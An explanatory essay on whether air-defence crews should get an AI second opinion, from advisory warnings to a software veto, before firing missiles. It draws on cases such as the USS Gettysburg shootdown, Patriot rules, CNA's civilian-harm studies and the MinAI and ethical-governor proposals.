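# Machine second opinions before a missile launch: identification checks and the authority to fire

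## How a missile launch is decided and where a machine check would fit

Air defence means finding aircraft and missiles that may be about to attack and shooting them down before they arrive. Crews on warships and at missile batteries on land work mostly from radar screens, seldom see what they fire at, and sometimes fire at the wrong thing. In December 2024, the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a cruise missile and shot it down as it was returning to land on its carrier, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

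One proposed remedy is software, increasingly AI, that identifies the contact separately from the crew and compares its answer with theirs before a missile is fired. This second-opinion layer could range from a system that only shows a warning to one that locks the launcher. It would be added to a process that already uses a good deal of software and sometimes allows only seconds for a decision.

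### From first contact to launch

In its field manual for air and missile defence, the U.S. Army (2020) calls the whole chain the "engagement sequence" and names six steps: surveil; detect; track and identify; evaluate the threat and assign a weapon; engage; and assess. Other services use different terms for much the same actions.

On a US cruiser, the work happens in the combat information center, a room full of consoles. When the radar picks up an object, the combat system opens a track, which is a running record of the object's position, speed and height, along with any identification as friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. *Division Officer Training*, a US Navy text from an older generation of ships, describes an air tracker and an identification operator working on that record under a tracking supervisor, who reports to the ship's weapons coordinator.

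After a contact has been labelled, threat evaluation determines whether it matters by working out what it is heading for, where it would hit and when. Somebody then has to choose a weapon to use against it. *The Detect-to-Engage Sequence*, a Navy training chapter, puts the reader in the role of the tactical action officer, who runs the fight from the combat information center of a cruiser some 300 nautical miles off an invented hostile country. The officer tells the team what is coming, picks a surface-to-air missile and informs the commander who runs air defence for the group of ships. A computer uses the target's course and speed to predict where the missile would meet it. Once that point is within the missile's range and the system has locked on, the officer authorises the launch. The captain may also make that decision in person.

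On land, the person who decides to fire can be much further from the launcher, or right next to it. The Army's "kill chain", the line of commanders who can authorise a shot, starts with the area air defence commander, who controls air-defence fire across a whole theatre of war. When an attack is close, the authority may pass down as far as the leader of a single Avenger team, which operates a short-range launcher.

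Once ordered to fire, a crew has choices that affect any later check. It can fire one missile, look at the result and fire again if needed. When time is short, it can fire a salvo of two missiles almost together, which leaves no time to reconsider between shots. If a missile still depends on its launcher after firing, the crew may be able to break off the attack in mid-air by withdrawing guidance or commanding the missile to destroy itself. A Patriot missile relies on support from its ground radar during flight, but the much smaller Stinger guides itself from the moment it leaves the tube and cannot be called back.

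### Seconds and minutes

The time available for these steps depends on the incoming threat. Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript* records a February 2024 CBS broadcast about the Houthis, the Yemeni movement then firing on shipping. In it, Commander Justin Smith, captain of the destroyer USS Mason, says he could detect a Houthi ballistic missile one to two minutes out, which left him 9 to 15 seconds to decide what to do. In that time a captain has to choose a weapon as well as decide whether to fire, according to the CBS News article on the broadcast, *U.S. Navy three-star admiral discusses the mission*.

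Other threats allow more time, though a few allow hardly any more. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)* (Jones, Kress and colleagues, 2020), a Naval Postgraduate School project, splits the sequence into 17 decisions, from collecting sensor data to authorising a second attack, and estimates the time from detection to impact. Defenders would have about 59 minutes against a Chinese WZ-8 drone and 9.7 minutes against a DF-21D missile. The hypersonic DF-17, at roughly 206 kilometres a minute, would cross the 310-kilometre reach of a warship's radar in a minute and a half. Divided equally among the 17 decisions, that leaves about three and a half minutes for each against the drone and five seconds against the DF-17. These figures are rough because the team worked from open sources and modelled a single attacker, flying straight at constant speed, against defenders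 who never miss.

A ten-second check would therefore make little difference against the drone but could take all the time a destroyer captain has against a ballistic missile. The contacts that crews most regret shooting, however, are slow by these standards. An airliner at 900 kilometres an hour takes nearly seven minutes to cover 100 kilometres. The pressure on a crew depends on how much time they believe they have, and so on what they believe the contact to be. Many cruise missiles fly at about the speed of an airliner, so crews cannot tell the two apart by speed alone.

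### What an identification rests on

*Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), a doctrine publication of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, defines combat identification as the process of characterising a detected object accurately enough to support a decision to engage it. The 2023 edition changed one word of the definition, "attaining" to "achieving", according to the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations*. How accurate the identification must be depends on the danger.

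The strongest evidence is usually a reply to IFF, identification friend or foe. The ship or battery sends a radio query, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft answers with a code. A valid encrypted reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is poor evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft may have a dead transponder, the wrong code for the day, or an antenna blocked by its own wing in a turn. The ship's or battery's own equipment can also be at fault. Gettysburg's IFF had several intermittent faults, including stale data on the display, and The War Zone reports that the people on watch did not know it was failing. The problem is not new. The Pentagon's requirements council ordered the Air, Land, Sea Application Center's *MTTP for Combat Identification in a Joint Integrated Air Defense System (IFF)* (2002) to strengthen the procedures for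 Mode 4, the encrypted IFF of the time.

Friendly aircraft also report their own positions over data links, chiefly Link 16, the network that connects US ships and fighters. The ship matches each report to a radar track. This fails when the network drops out. It can also fail less noticeably when two units' tracks are slightly misaligned, so that one aircraft appears twice or its label is attached to a nearby aircraft. In either case, a friendly jet can end up labelled "unknown". Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the two jets Gettysburg fired on carried that label.

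Crews also judge an aircraft by its behaviour. Commanders set corridors, heights and times for friendly traffic, and crews may presume that an aircraft keeping to them is friendly. If it breaks them, and nothing else identifies it, they may presume the opposite. The Joint Chiefs call this procedural identification, as distinct from positive identification from IFF, sight or other physical evidence. Crews using it can mistake a friendly pilot for an enemy if the pilot cuts a corner because fuel is short, or never received the latest airspace order. Flight path can also mislead, because a jet returning to its carrier descends towards the ships, as an attacking missile does.

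Radar emissions help identify an aircraft because different aircraft carry different radars, and a receiver can often tell the types apart. But countries on both sides of a war may have bought the same radar, many aircraft fly with theirs switched off, and a missile crew whose receiver gives only a bearing can match the signal to the wrong contact. To recognise airliners, the crew can check timetables, published air routes and civil transponder signals. But flights leave late and divert around storms, and transponders can fail. The positions that many airliners broadcast come from satellite navigation, which jamming distorts, often in places where people are firing missiles. The crew can also call an unknown aircraft by radio, though its pilot may be on another frequency or may not realise the call is for him.

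Software already does some of this sorting. Aegis, the combat system on US cruisers and destroyers, and Patriot can both assign identities automatically. The Joint Chiefs say this saves work and time in a crowded sky, but warn that it can lead to friendly fire, attacks on civilians or accidental protection for the enemy. Some ships pool their radar measurements in one network and can all apply an identification rule that an operator enters at a single console. So the crew's identification, which a new layer would check, already depends partly on software. To count as a second opinion, a new program has to start from the evidence, because one that builds on the crew's label would add very little.

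### Permission to fire, and the firing modes

Even after a crew identifies a contact, the rules of engagement determine whether it may fire. These are a military authority's orders on when its forces may start or continue fighting, and within what limits. They might, for instance, restrict a pilot from firing at a target beyond visual range. Commanders adjust how freely crews may fire by setting a weapons control status, so permission to fire at the same unknown track can change during the day. Under "weapons free" crews may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly, under "weapons tight" only at what they have identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold" only in self-defence or on a specific order.

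The Joint Chiefs also distinguish three kinds of authority. Identification authority is the right to label a track. Commit authority is the right to prepare for a shot, for example by ordering a battery to follow a target. Engagement authority is the right to permit the shot. Commit authority does not include engagement authority, and even when one unit holds both, the decision to engage is separate. Software that relabels a track would therefore affect a different officer's authority than software that stops a launch.

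Unit commanders always have the right and the obligation to defend their unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. U.S. Air Force doctrine treats that right of self-defence as inherent in every set of rules, though local instructions determine whether it covers the defence of others. A captain who thinks a missile is heading for the ship can therefore fire without anyone's permission. Requiring extra permission from headquarters would not prevent a mistaken launch in such a case, which is one reason people look for a check on the ship itself.

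The firing mode determines how much of the remaining decision belongs to a person. In some modes the system recommends a shot and waits for a person to approve it, while in others it fires unless someone stops it. An early U.S. Army manual for the Patriot describes automatic and semiautomatic modes for engagement, and separate automatic and manual modes for identification. A crew can therefore fire by hand at a target that only the software has identified.

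After Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003, the Army restricted automatic fire. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, crews may now engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode. They may use either mode against ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, and they typically use automatic. The restriction can fail if the system misidentifies an aircraft, because the mode allowed depends on how the system classifies the target. In one of the 2003 cases, it had classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile.

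Jones and colleagues place each of their 17 decisions on a ten-level scale of automation that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. At level 5 the machine carries out its suggestion if a person approves. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to object and then goes ahead, so a shot would be fired by default. The team thought the attack itself was risky enough to keep at level 5. But when they set the level of all 17 decisions by risk, the sequence ran too slowly for the threat that allowed 9.7 minutes, and they concluded that it needed more automation. Time pressure of this kind makes modes that fire unless stopped attractive even to people who would much rather not have them.

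### Two ways to be wrong

A crew can err by firing at something it should have left alone (a wrong engagement) or by failing to fire in time at an attacker (a missed threat). With the evidence fixed, the crew can change only how sure it must be before it fires. Requiring more certainty spares some friendly aircraft but lets some attackers through.

A simple calculation shows how sure a commander might need to be before firing. Let *p* be the chance, on all the evidence, that the contact is attacking, *W* the harm from a wrong engagement, and *M* the harm from a missed threat. If a shot would stop the attack, firing has the lower expected harm when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *W*, that is, when *p* is greater than *W* / (*W* + *M*). Suppose a commander rates the loss of a ship and its crew ten times as bad as the loss of a friendly jet. The threshold is then one in eleven, so firing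 can make sense even when the contact is probably a friend. If the contact might instead be an airliner carrying as many people as the ship, the two harms are about equal and the threshold rises to one half. Nobody in a combat information center does this calculation. They rely instead on the rules of engagement and the weapons control status, which are set in advance. The Joint Chiefs acknowledge and accept that under a mass attack, a commander may have to settle for weaker identification and more friendly fire to keep a "leaker" from getting through.

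*M* also depends on what else could still stop the missile. A US destroyer in the Red Sea used its close-in gun to shoot down a cruise missile about a mile away, so a captain who waits still has another defense, though a limited one.

The mix of traffic matters at least as much as the threshold. In the first 30 days of the 2003 Iraq war, according to Brookings, coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties while Patriot batteries faced nine ballistic missile attacks. An identification system that recognised all nine attacks and mislabelled only one friendly sortie in a thousand as hostile would still produce 41 false hostiles. More than four in five of its hostile labels would be wrong, and a crew that trusted them would mostly be shooting at its own side.

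With the same evidence, reducing wrong engagements means missing more threats, and vice versa. Better evidence can reduce both errors at once. A second-opinion layer might add evidence if it detects something the crew has missed. Or it might only raise the threshold for firing, which would reduce wrong engagements but increase missed threats. The benefit of combining two checks depends on how often both are wrong about the same contact.

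### Where the layer could sit and what it could do

A layer that checks tracks before anyone declares them hostile has the most time but the least evidence. It can point out that an unknown contact matches a scheduled flight, or flag an attacker that the crew has taken for routine traffic. But it has to judge every track in the sky, and the Iraq figures suggest how many false alarms even a good system would raise.

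A machine check between the declaration and the launch has far fewer tracks to assess, and usually more data on each, but it uses up some of the captain's 9 to 15 seconds. A designer could reduce this delay by having the software assess tracks continuously from first detection, so that a result is ready when the crew reaches for the launch key.

A check made after launch does not delay the defence, and it can use the missile's time of flight. At the speed Jones and colleagues give for the Navy's SM-2 missile, about 72 kilometres a minute, that is about 17 seconds for a target 20 kilometres away and well over two minutes at the missile's full range. This works only with missiles that a crew can still abort, and public accounts do not always make clear when a crew has done so. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Gettysburg's second missile "deactivated before impact", while The War Zone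 reported that it passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet and hit the sea. A mistaken abort is also worse than a mistaken delay before launch, because the attacker is closer by then and the ship has one fewer missile.

The layer's power is a separate matter from its position. An advisory check shows its view and leaves the crew free to ignore it. A veto can block a launch but cannot start one. Required concurrence means that no launch happens unless the crew and the machine both call the target hostile. A veto and required concurrence sound alike, and they do agree whenever the machine is sure of its answer. They come apart when it is unsure or broken. Suppose the crew has called a contact hostile and wants to fire:

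| Machine's answer | Advisory check | Veto | Required concurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | Crew may fire | Crew may fire | Crew may fire |
| Friendly or neutral | Warning; crew may fire | No launch | No launch |
| Unknown | Crew may fire | Crew may fire | No launch |
| No answer in time | Crew may fire | Crew may fire | No launch |

Design choices can make one kind of check work like another. A veto that also blocks the launch when the machine answers "unknown" or doesn't answer is equivalent to required concurrence. If the crew can cancel a veto by pressing a button, it works like an advisory check with a delay, and its value depends on how readily crews cancel it.

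If the crew behaves as it did before, a veto or required concurrence can only prevent launches, so it cannot cause more wrong engagements or help a crew that has overlooked an attacker. An advisory check can make the crew more or less likely to fire. It is therefore the only form that could reduce missed threats, but also the only one that could lead a hesitant crew to fire at an airliner.

None of the three checks may start an engagement. In a Patriot battery's automatic mode, by contrast, the software starts the shot and the operator can veto it. A veto layer reverses those roles, so people start the shot and software can stop it. A battery could combine automatic fire with a veto layer, and one program could then start launches and another block them while the crew watched. Required concurrence would rule out automatic fire because it needs a person's agreement every time.

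## The case for a machine that advises and leaves the launch to people

The advisory check changes the least of the three designs. The crew sees one more identification of the contact, and the officers who can authorise a shot today still can.

The argument for an advisory machine begins with human error. Crews misread contacts when they are tired, frightened or short of time, and the evidence that would have corrected them is often already on board, on a screen nobody is watching or in a list nobody has opened. A program can compare every track with every flight plan, transponder reply and position report as thoroughly at the end of a watch as at the start. Devitt, Scholz and colleagues (2021), in *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit*, describe software of this kind as a "safety net". In their view, it gives people a chance to catch a mistake they are about to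 make and does no harm when they would have decided correctly anyway. They concede, however, that the software may mistake a lawful target for a protected one, and someone may then call off a strike that should have gone ahead. If the software only advises, that happens only when the crew accepts the bad advice.

A warning works by changing how likely the crew thinks an attack is. Suppose a crew puts the chance that a contact is attacking at 80 per cent, or odds of four to one, and the software then classifies it as friendly. If the software gives that result for 90 per cent of friendly aircraft and 10 per cent of attackers, the result is nine times as likely for a friendly aircraft as for an attacker, so the crew should divide its odds by nine. The new odds are four to nine, or a 31 per cent chance of attack. Under the made-up thresholds used earlier, that is low enough to hold fire if the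 contact might be a full airliner, where the threshold was one half, but not if it might be a single friendly jet, where the threshold was one in eleven.

The software estimates only what the contact is. Somebody also has to weigh the harm of shooting at the wrong target against the harm of holding fire on a real attacker, so a captain could take a good warning fully into account and still be right to shoot. The need to weigh those harms is probably the best reason for leaving the launch with people.

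### Two thousand mistakes

Much of the evidence on human error comes from CNA, a non-profit in Virginia that does analysis for the US Navy, and particularly from its researcher Larry Lewis. Lewis now studies harm to civilians, but the method came from work on friendly fire, as he and Ilachinski recount in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022). American fire caused a significant share of American casualties in the 1991 Gulf War, and the Pentagon set up a joint team to work on combat identification. CNA's analysts reconstructed mock friendly-fire incidents from the team's exercises. In 2003 they did the same for real incidents in Iraq, using investigation reports, press accounts and recordings from combat systems and data links. They found that in one case a pilot had linked information about a threat to the wrong place, where there were civilians and friendly troops.

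CNA has since examined about 2,000 incidents in which military operations harmed civilians in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen. Lewis and Ilachinski sort them by how the harm happened. In what they call collateral damage, forces attack a real military target and harm civilians near it. Sometimes the commander expected this and judged it proportionate, but more often nobody knew the civilians were there, or the weapon had an unexpected effect.

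Misidentification happens when forces attack civilians because they mistake them for the target. It can be a misperception, where people look or behave like a threat. For example, soldiers at checkpoints warned drivers with a green laser, then fired on those who took it as a signal to proceed. It can also be a misassociation, where information about a real target gets attached to someone else. A drone crew may correctly follow a fighter's vehicle, then switch to a different one without noticing.

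In Afghanistan, misidentification accounted for about half of the incidents. Commanders had assumed they were hitting valid targets and harming bystanders, and the precautions they took between 2006 and 2008 did not stop the number of incidents from rising. For the whole collection, Devitt and colleagues, who include Lewis, give no percentage but write that the "vast majority" of cases came from human error, either because people missed signs that civilians were present or because they mistook civilians for combatants.

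These errors seem to follow patterns, which matters because the people building an alert need to know what it should detect. After CNA's analysts explained to commanders in Afghanistan how the incidents were happening, the commanders changed their orders on air strikes and checkpoints without any help from AI, and civilian harm fell by 20 per cent within a year.

Lewis and Ilachinski propose four alerts to start with:

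- One would watch the area around a target for people moving into it, which drone operators can miss because they often zoom in during the last moments.
- Another would compare the latest pictures with those that planners used to estimate the risk to civilians, and point out changes such as extra vehicles beside a building.
- A misassociation alert would notice that the vehicle under surveillance is no longer the same vehicle.
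- The last would recognise protective symbols such as the red cross, which are hard to see through an infrared camera.

The misassociation alert is the one with the closest counterpart in air defence, where software could check whether a track label has jumped from one aircraft to a neighbouring one.

Lewis and Ilachinski also examine a US drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021. The crew struck a car, believing its driver was a suicide bomber. He was an aid worker, and the strike killed ten civilians. Earlier that day the car had reportedly stopped at the premises of his organisation, which was registered with the US government's aid agency. American analysts routinely check whether a vehicle visits suspected enemy locations, but they had no similar process for visits that suggest the driver is innocent. Lewis and Ilachinski suggest that a fuller picture of civilian activity and an alert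 when people entered the area might have helped. They add that software might pause an attack when it detects such signs, which would go beyond giving advice.

It is unclear how far this evidence applies to a missile crew. The incidents are mostly attacks on people, vehicles and buildings on the ground, where forces sometimes had hours to look. All of them ended in harm, so they cannot be used to estimate how often the same alerts would have sounded during correct attacks, or how many real threats would have escaped while someone checked. People made the identifications, so the incidents also give little indication of how many errors a machine would have made in their place. CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation*, a 2023 update, lists 12 pathways to harm. CNA's analysts judge that AI could at least partly mitigate all of them, but no one has yet measured this in operations.

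A comparison program also cannot address some causes. In a later report drawing on more than 2,000 cases, CNA (2024) names four general kinds of failure: breakdowns in communication and command, poor understanding of the civilian environment, cognitive bias and false assumptions, and neglect of possible precautions. A second identification could help with poor understanding and false assumptions, but it would help much less when a crew never received an order.

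### Catching mistakes or saving time

Software that identifies contacts can be used to find reasons to doubt a decision to fire, or to help people reach that decision sooner. The classifier might be the same in both cases, but developers would test the first use by counting the mistakes it caught and the second by timing the operator. For most of the programmes that are furthest along, the stated purpose is to speed up the decision.

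Staff who plan air strikes have the tools that come closest to a check on mistakes. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes two from Palantir, a US data company. The first, Collateral Concern Check, searches a circle around a proposed target for schools, hospitals, housing and other civilian sites. Commanders choose the radius, the lists to search and the number of times to repeat the search, which always includes the No Strike List, a worldwide register of certain civilian facilities. Staff have to run the search, but they still make the decision. This requirement is a useful variation on the advisory check because it at least makes staff look for civilian sites.

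The second tool, Target Workbench, has optional AI that checks photographs, video, social media and reports from aid groups for signs of civilians. A targeting officer confirms or rejects each finding, and confirmed findings can go into the first tool's search.

Even these tools are promoted partly for their speed. David Deptula, a retired general who led air operations early in the Afghan war, recalls planners telling him in 2015 that a target in Syria could take more than 45 days to approve, and faster vetting would shorten that. He likes the tools but thinks they would have no use in a war with China, where he expects thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which campaigns for fewer civilian casualties, sees a tension between the speed AI offers and the care needed to find out who is in a building. An air-defence crew always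 faces that tension and is far less able to choose care over speed.

#### Project Overwatch

The best-publicised recent example is Project Overwatch, which Lockheed Martin (2026) announced in February after a test flight of its F-35 fighter at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. F-35 pilots usually deal with things too far away to see. The jet's antennas pick up radio signals, its software combines them with other sensor readings, and the pilot sees the result as icons. Some signals are ambiguous, for instance when a familiar radar switches to an unfamiliar mode. Lockheed says its machine-learning model resolved such ambiguities among "emitters", a military term that usually means radars and communications equipment (Breaking Defense, *Lockheed test-flies F-35 with artificial intelligence to quickly ID unknown contacts*, 2026). The model was small enough to run on the jet's own computers.

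Lockheed calls this the first time a tactical AI model has generated "an independent Combat ID on the pilot's display" in flight. Combat ID is short for combat identification, and "independent" appears to mean that the model produced its own identification. Aviation A2Z's *Most Advanced Fighter Jet in the World Using New AI Tech* (2026) describes the pilot seeing the existing system's answer and the model's at the same time. That would be a full second opinion, but Lockheed does not mention it in its release. Lockheed built the model into the system that fuses the F-35's sensor data, so it worked from signals the same aircraft had collected, not from separate evidence.

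Back on the ground, engineers used an automated tool to label emitters the model had not met before. They retrained it to recognise the new class, which Lockheed says took minutes, and loaded the new version for the next flight. The US Air Force already collects unfamiliar signals from around the world and sends aircraft updated files. This takes hours for a growing number of systems and can take months for older aircraft, so doing it in minutes would be a real gain. But if the tool labels a friendly radar as hostile, the model will learn that mistake just as quickly, and Lockheed does not explain how anyone checks the labels.

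Lockheed did not publish the model's accuracy or the number of emitters it had to sort, saying only that more training would improve reliability and accuracy. The company paid for the work itself, and The Aviationist, in *F-35 Tested with AI-Enhanced Combat Identification Capability* (2026), said it was unclear whether the model would be included in the jet's current upgrades. No later flight test appears to have been reported.

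Lockheed Martin says the model helps pilots understand threats faster so that they can decide more quickly, and promises on a promotional page, *Dominance in the Skies*, that they will "act sooner". The Aviationist thinks the model will most likely be used to spot air-defence radars on the ground. A missile crew would have the opposite problem of identifying the aircraft, and a model that sorts radio signals would have nothing to sort if the aircraft was not transmitting.

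#### Startle, Sycoiea and the Pentagon's request

Five years earlier, in 2021, the Royal Navy had tested two AI programs that advise air-defence crews. The tests took place on the destroyer HMS Dragon and the frigate HMS Lancaster during an exercise off Scotland that included live supersonic missiles as targets, according to MarineLink's *UK Royal Navy Tests AI at Sea to Counter Missile Threats*. Startle, from the company Roke, monitored the air picture and gave sailors live recommendations and alerts. Sycoiea, from CGI, built on this by identifying the nearest threat and suggesting how to deal with it, which are the threat-evaluation and weapon-assignment steps of the engagement sequence. The Navy said it aimed to detect threats earlier, engage them faster and choose weapons better. Alerts can catch a missile that sailors have overlooked, but the Navy did not present either program as a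 way to prevent mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft or airliners.

In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, asked companies for software to identify space and missile threats. Peck reports in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) that the office wants the software to combine radar, video, satellite images and intelligence reports and issue "confidence-scored alerts". The office says existing tools struggle to distinguish objects flying close together. Companies must show gains in both speed and accuracy.

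A confidence score would suit an advisory check well because a crew could compare it with how sure the situation requires them to be, as in the calculation above. A plain "hostile" or "friendly" does not distinguish a near-certainty from a guess. But a score of 90 per cent is useful only if about nine in ten of the alerts that carry it turn out to be right. In Peck's account, the office wants data displayed within five seconds of its arrival, and preferably within two. Five seconds is a long delay for a destroyer captain who has 9 to 15 seconds to decide. The office sets no number for accuracy and asks only for a "significant" improvement on present systems.

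The request also allows the same alerts to feed automated workflows with no analyst in between. The software is therefore limited to advice only by how a military connects it, and a later commander could connect it differently.

### When both opinions rest on the same data

A fundamental objection is that if the software and the crew rely on the same radar, IFF receiver and data link, a fault in any of them misleads both. The earlier example divided the odds by nine on the assumption that the software's mistakes were independent of the crew's. If the software simply repeats what the crew has already concluded from the same evidence, the divisor should be one, which leaves the odds unchanged. The crew might then be worse off than without the software, because they could mistake its agreement for confirmation.

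Advocates can answer, first, that people often make mistakes even when they have good data. In 2015 an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Afghanistan run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières. Devitt and colleagues point out that the charity had told the military where the hospital was and that the building was on the No Strike List. Nobody checked the aiming point against that list at the time. Simple software with access to both could have done so and raised the alarm, without any new data.

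They can also give the software evidence that the crew lacks. Devitt (2022) notes that AI may be able to combine information that human senses can't detect, such as infrared and hyperspectral images, which record light in many narrow bands. CNA regards the civilian environment as a blind spot in targeting. Its 2023 update describes a system that the US aid agency USAID was then developing. Hospitals and aid groups would report their locations to the system, which could pass the reports to military systems over links such as Link 16. The equivalent for a missile crew would be a live feed of airline traffic from civil controllers.

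Devitt and colleagues add TIDY, a method that other researchers published in 2013 for handling sources that may be copying one another. The software groups sources that resemble each other, for example because they belong to the same organisation or report from the same place. It then draws on a spread of groups and gives less weight to sources that have been unreliable. Once the truth is known, it updates its estimates of which sources are reliable and which tend to agree with each other. In air defence, this would stop two ships that share one radar picture from being counted as two independent sources. But TIDY was designed for reports from people, and it may not work as well on radar tracks in the last seconds before a launch.

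These replies are convincing for mistakes of attention but less convincing for mistakes caused by faulty equipment. For example, a program that trusted the stale IFF display on USS Gettysburg would have repeated its error. A better design would check the age of each IFF response and warn the crew that the IFF was failing. That advice would be valuable and might not require AI.

The reply about extra evidence also depends on people to gather that evidence and keep it current. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) thinks that bad data probably led to the apparent US strike on an Iranian elementary school in March 2026. She writes that under the previous administration, the Pentagon had hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm and instructed them to use AI as part of that work. The Pentagon has since eliminated the posts.

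## The case for a machine that can forbid a launch

A crew can read a warning, disbelieve it and fire anyway. A veto takes away that option, so the machine would stop the launch however sure the crew was, whether the machine was right or wrong.

The most developed proposal for a machine that can forbid a launch comes from Australia. Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, call it minimally-just AI, or MinAI. They want weapons to carry software that recognises protected people, places and symbols and calls off an attack on them, even if a person has ordered it. "Protected" mostly means protected by the law of war, which covers hospitals, people who are surrendering and those too badly wounded to fight. Scholz later developed the idea with Devitt, Lewis and another colleague in the work that describes such software as a safety net.

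In the 2018 design, people choose the target and send its details to the weapon. If the weapon's software then detects something protected that the planners had not expected, it drops the order, follows a preset failsafe and keeps a log for later review. It cannot pick another target. Galliott and Scholz have in mind cases such as a missile fired at a Red Cross building, or a guided bomb that reaches a railway bridge just as a passenger train does. They wrote partly to oppose the campaign to ban autonomous weapons, because they feared a ban would also rule out such software.

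### Arkin's ethical governor

The idea of a built-in refusal dates back at least to the late 2000s, when Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, and two colleagues designed an "ethical governor" for armed robots. They named it after the device that keeps a steam engine running within safe limits. The ethical governor sat between the software that chose the robot's actions and the hardware that carried them out, so every lethal action had to pass through it. Arkin's team meant it to force a second opinion before the robot fired.

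The governor first turned sensor data and mission information into simple statements, such as "the target is near a cultural landmark", and compared them with prohibitions drawn from the law of war and the rules of engagement. If any prohibition applied, it blocked the attack. If none did, it still blocked the attack unless an instruction required attacking that kind of target. If the attack passed both checks, the governor searched the available weapons and release points for the combination that would do the least harm to bystanders. If even that combination would do too much harm for a target of that importance, the robot did not fire.

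Arkin's team demonstrated this in simulation. In one run, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, inside a zone where its orders permitted attacks, and the governor blocked the strike because a cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy was surrounded by a hospital, a block of flats and a parked taxi. The governor rejected release points that would have damaged either building and chose one where the bomb might still kill the people in the taxi.

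The design assumed that a robot could identify its targets accurately and estimate how certain each identification was, but those two tasks are most of the problem a missile crew faces.

### Why forbidding might be easier

The taxi helps to explain why Galliott and Scholz wanted something simpler than Arkin's governor. They class the governor as "maximally-just" AI, or MaxAI, because it is meant to work out everything that is ethically permissible. Somebody has to weigh the lives of the people in the taxi against the value of destroying the convoy before accepting the risk to them. A programmer who automates that judgement has to turn disputed values into rules, and the rules may produce a fatal error when they conflict. With MinAI, the people who order the attack make that judgement, and the machine holds only a short list of things not to hit.

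Arkin's governor checked a robot's own choice of action, while MinAI checks a decision that a person has already made. MinAI is therefore much closer to a second opinion on a crew's decision.

The moral argument is that software which can only cancel attacks cannot start one that nobody ordered, so a person still chose the target of every attack that goes ahead. Galliott and Scholz conclude that militaries have a duty to develop MinAI, whereas MaxAI would be at best praiseworthy but not required, and might be unethical. Devitt and colleagues similarly say that MaxAI could make "life and death" decisions and MinAI only "life" decisions.

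The technical argument is that the list is short and some items on it are easy to recognise. A weapon can store the coordinates of hospitals and schools. Devitt and colleagues ran a standard object detector on images of a mobile military hospital, and it marked the tents, the trucks and the red crosses on them. When the outline of a cross fell inside the outline of a tent, a simple rule could classify the tent as protected. Two Australian companies, Cyborg Dynamics Engineering and Skyborne Technologies, tried a similar method to detect surrender. Their software picked out a person with a white flag, another with hands behind the head, and two people with their hands up and a rifle lying apart from them. Devitt and colleagues present these as examples and give no error rate.

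Protected people are much harder to recognize when nothing marks them. The research institute GIGA (2026) reports that autonomous weapons deployed in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan cannot reliably distinguish civilians from combatants in complex urban areas. A machine with a veto would have to make the same distinction to protect those civilians, and this is no easier when the purpose is to forbid an attack.

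Another part of the technical argument is now dated. In 2018 Galliott and Scholz could treat MaxAI as a distant goal because neural networks performed badly in open environments and could not explain their outputs. Devitt has since credited language models such as GPT-4 with "a remarkable degree of higher order reasoning", and AI has improved a great deal since GPT-4. Machines may therefore become good enough at the judgements that MinAI was designed to avoid, but the moral argument doesn't depend on machines making those judgements badly.

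### Eight possible outcomes

In an appendix, Devitt and colleagues work through the ways such a weapon could go right or wrong. A target is either protected or not, and the operator and the machine can each classify it correctly or incorrectly, which gives eight cases. The attack goes ahead only if both classify the target as unprotected.

| Target is really | Operator's view | Machine's answer | Result |
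|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | Protected | Protected | No attack |
| Protected | Protected | Not protected | No attack, because the operator holds fire |
| Protected | Not protected | Protected | No attack, because the machine blocks it |
| Protected | Not protected | Not protected | Protected target attacked |
| Not protected | Protected | Protected | Objective not achieved |
| Not protected | Protected | Not protected | Objective not achieved, because the operator holds fire |
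| Not protected | Not protected | Protected | Objective not achieved, because the machine blocks the attack |
| Not protected | Not protected | Not protected | Lawful attack |

Only one of the four cases with a protected target ends in an attack, when both the operator and the machine fail to recognize that the target is protected. The drawback is that three of the four cases with a lawful target end without an attack.

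That overstates the veto's drawbacks. In two of those three cases the operator wrongly decides that the target is protected and would hold fire without any machine. If the operator's judgement stays the same, the machine changes the result in only two of the eight cases. It prevents a wrong engagement when the operator misses a protected target that the machine recognises, and it prevents a lawful attack when the operator correctly identifies the target but the machine wrongly classifies it as protected.

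So the value of a veto depends on how often each of those two cases occurs and how much harm is at stake. The commander from the earlier calculation rates the loss of a ship and its crew as ten times as bad as the loss of a friendly jet. If each wrongly blocked shot meant losing the ship, the veto would have to save more than ten friendly jets for each attacker it wrongly protected. If it were saving airliners with as many people aboard as the ship, it would need to save only slightly more than one. The table doesn't show which scenario is more realistic because it has no frequencies, which depend partly on how often the crew and the machine make the same mistake.

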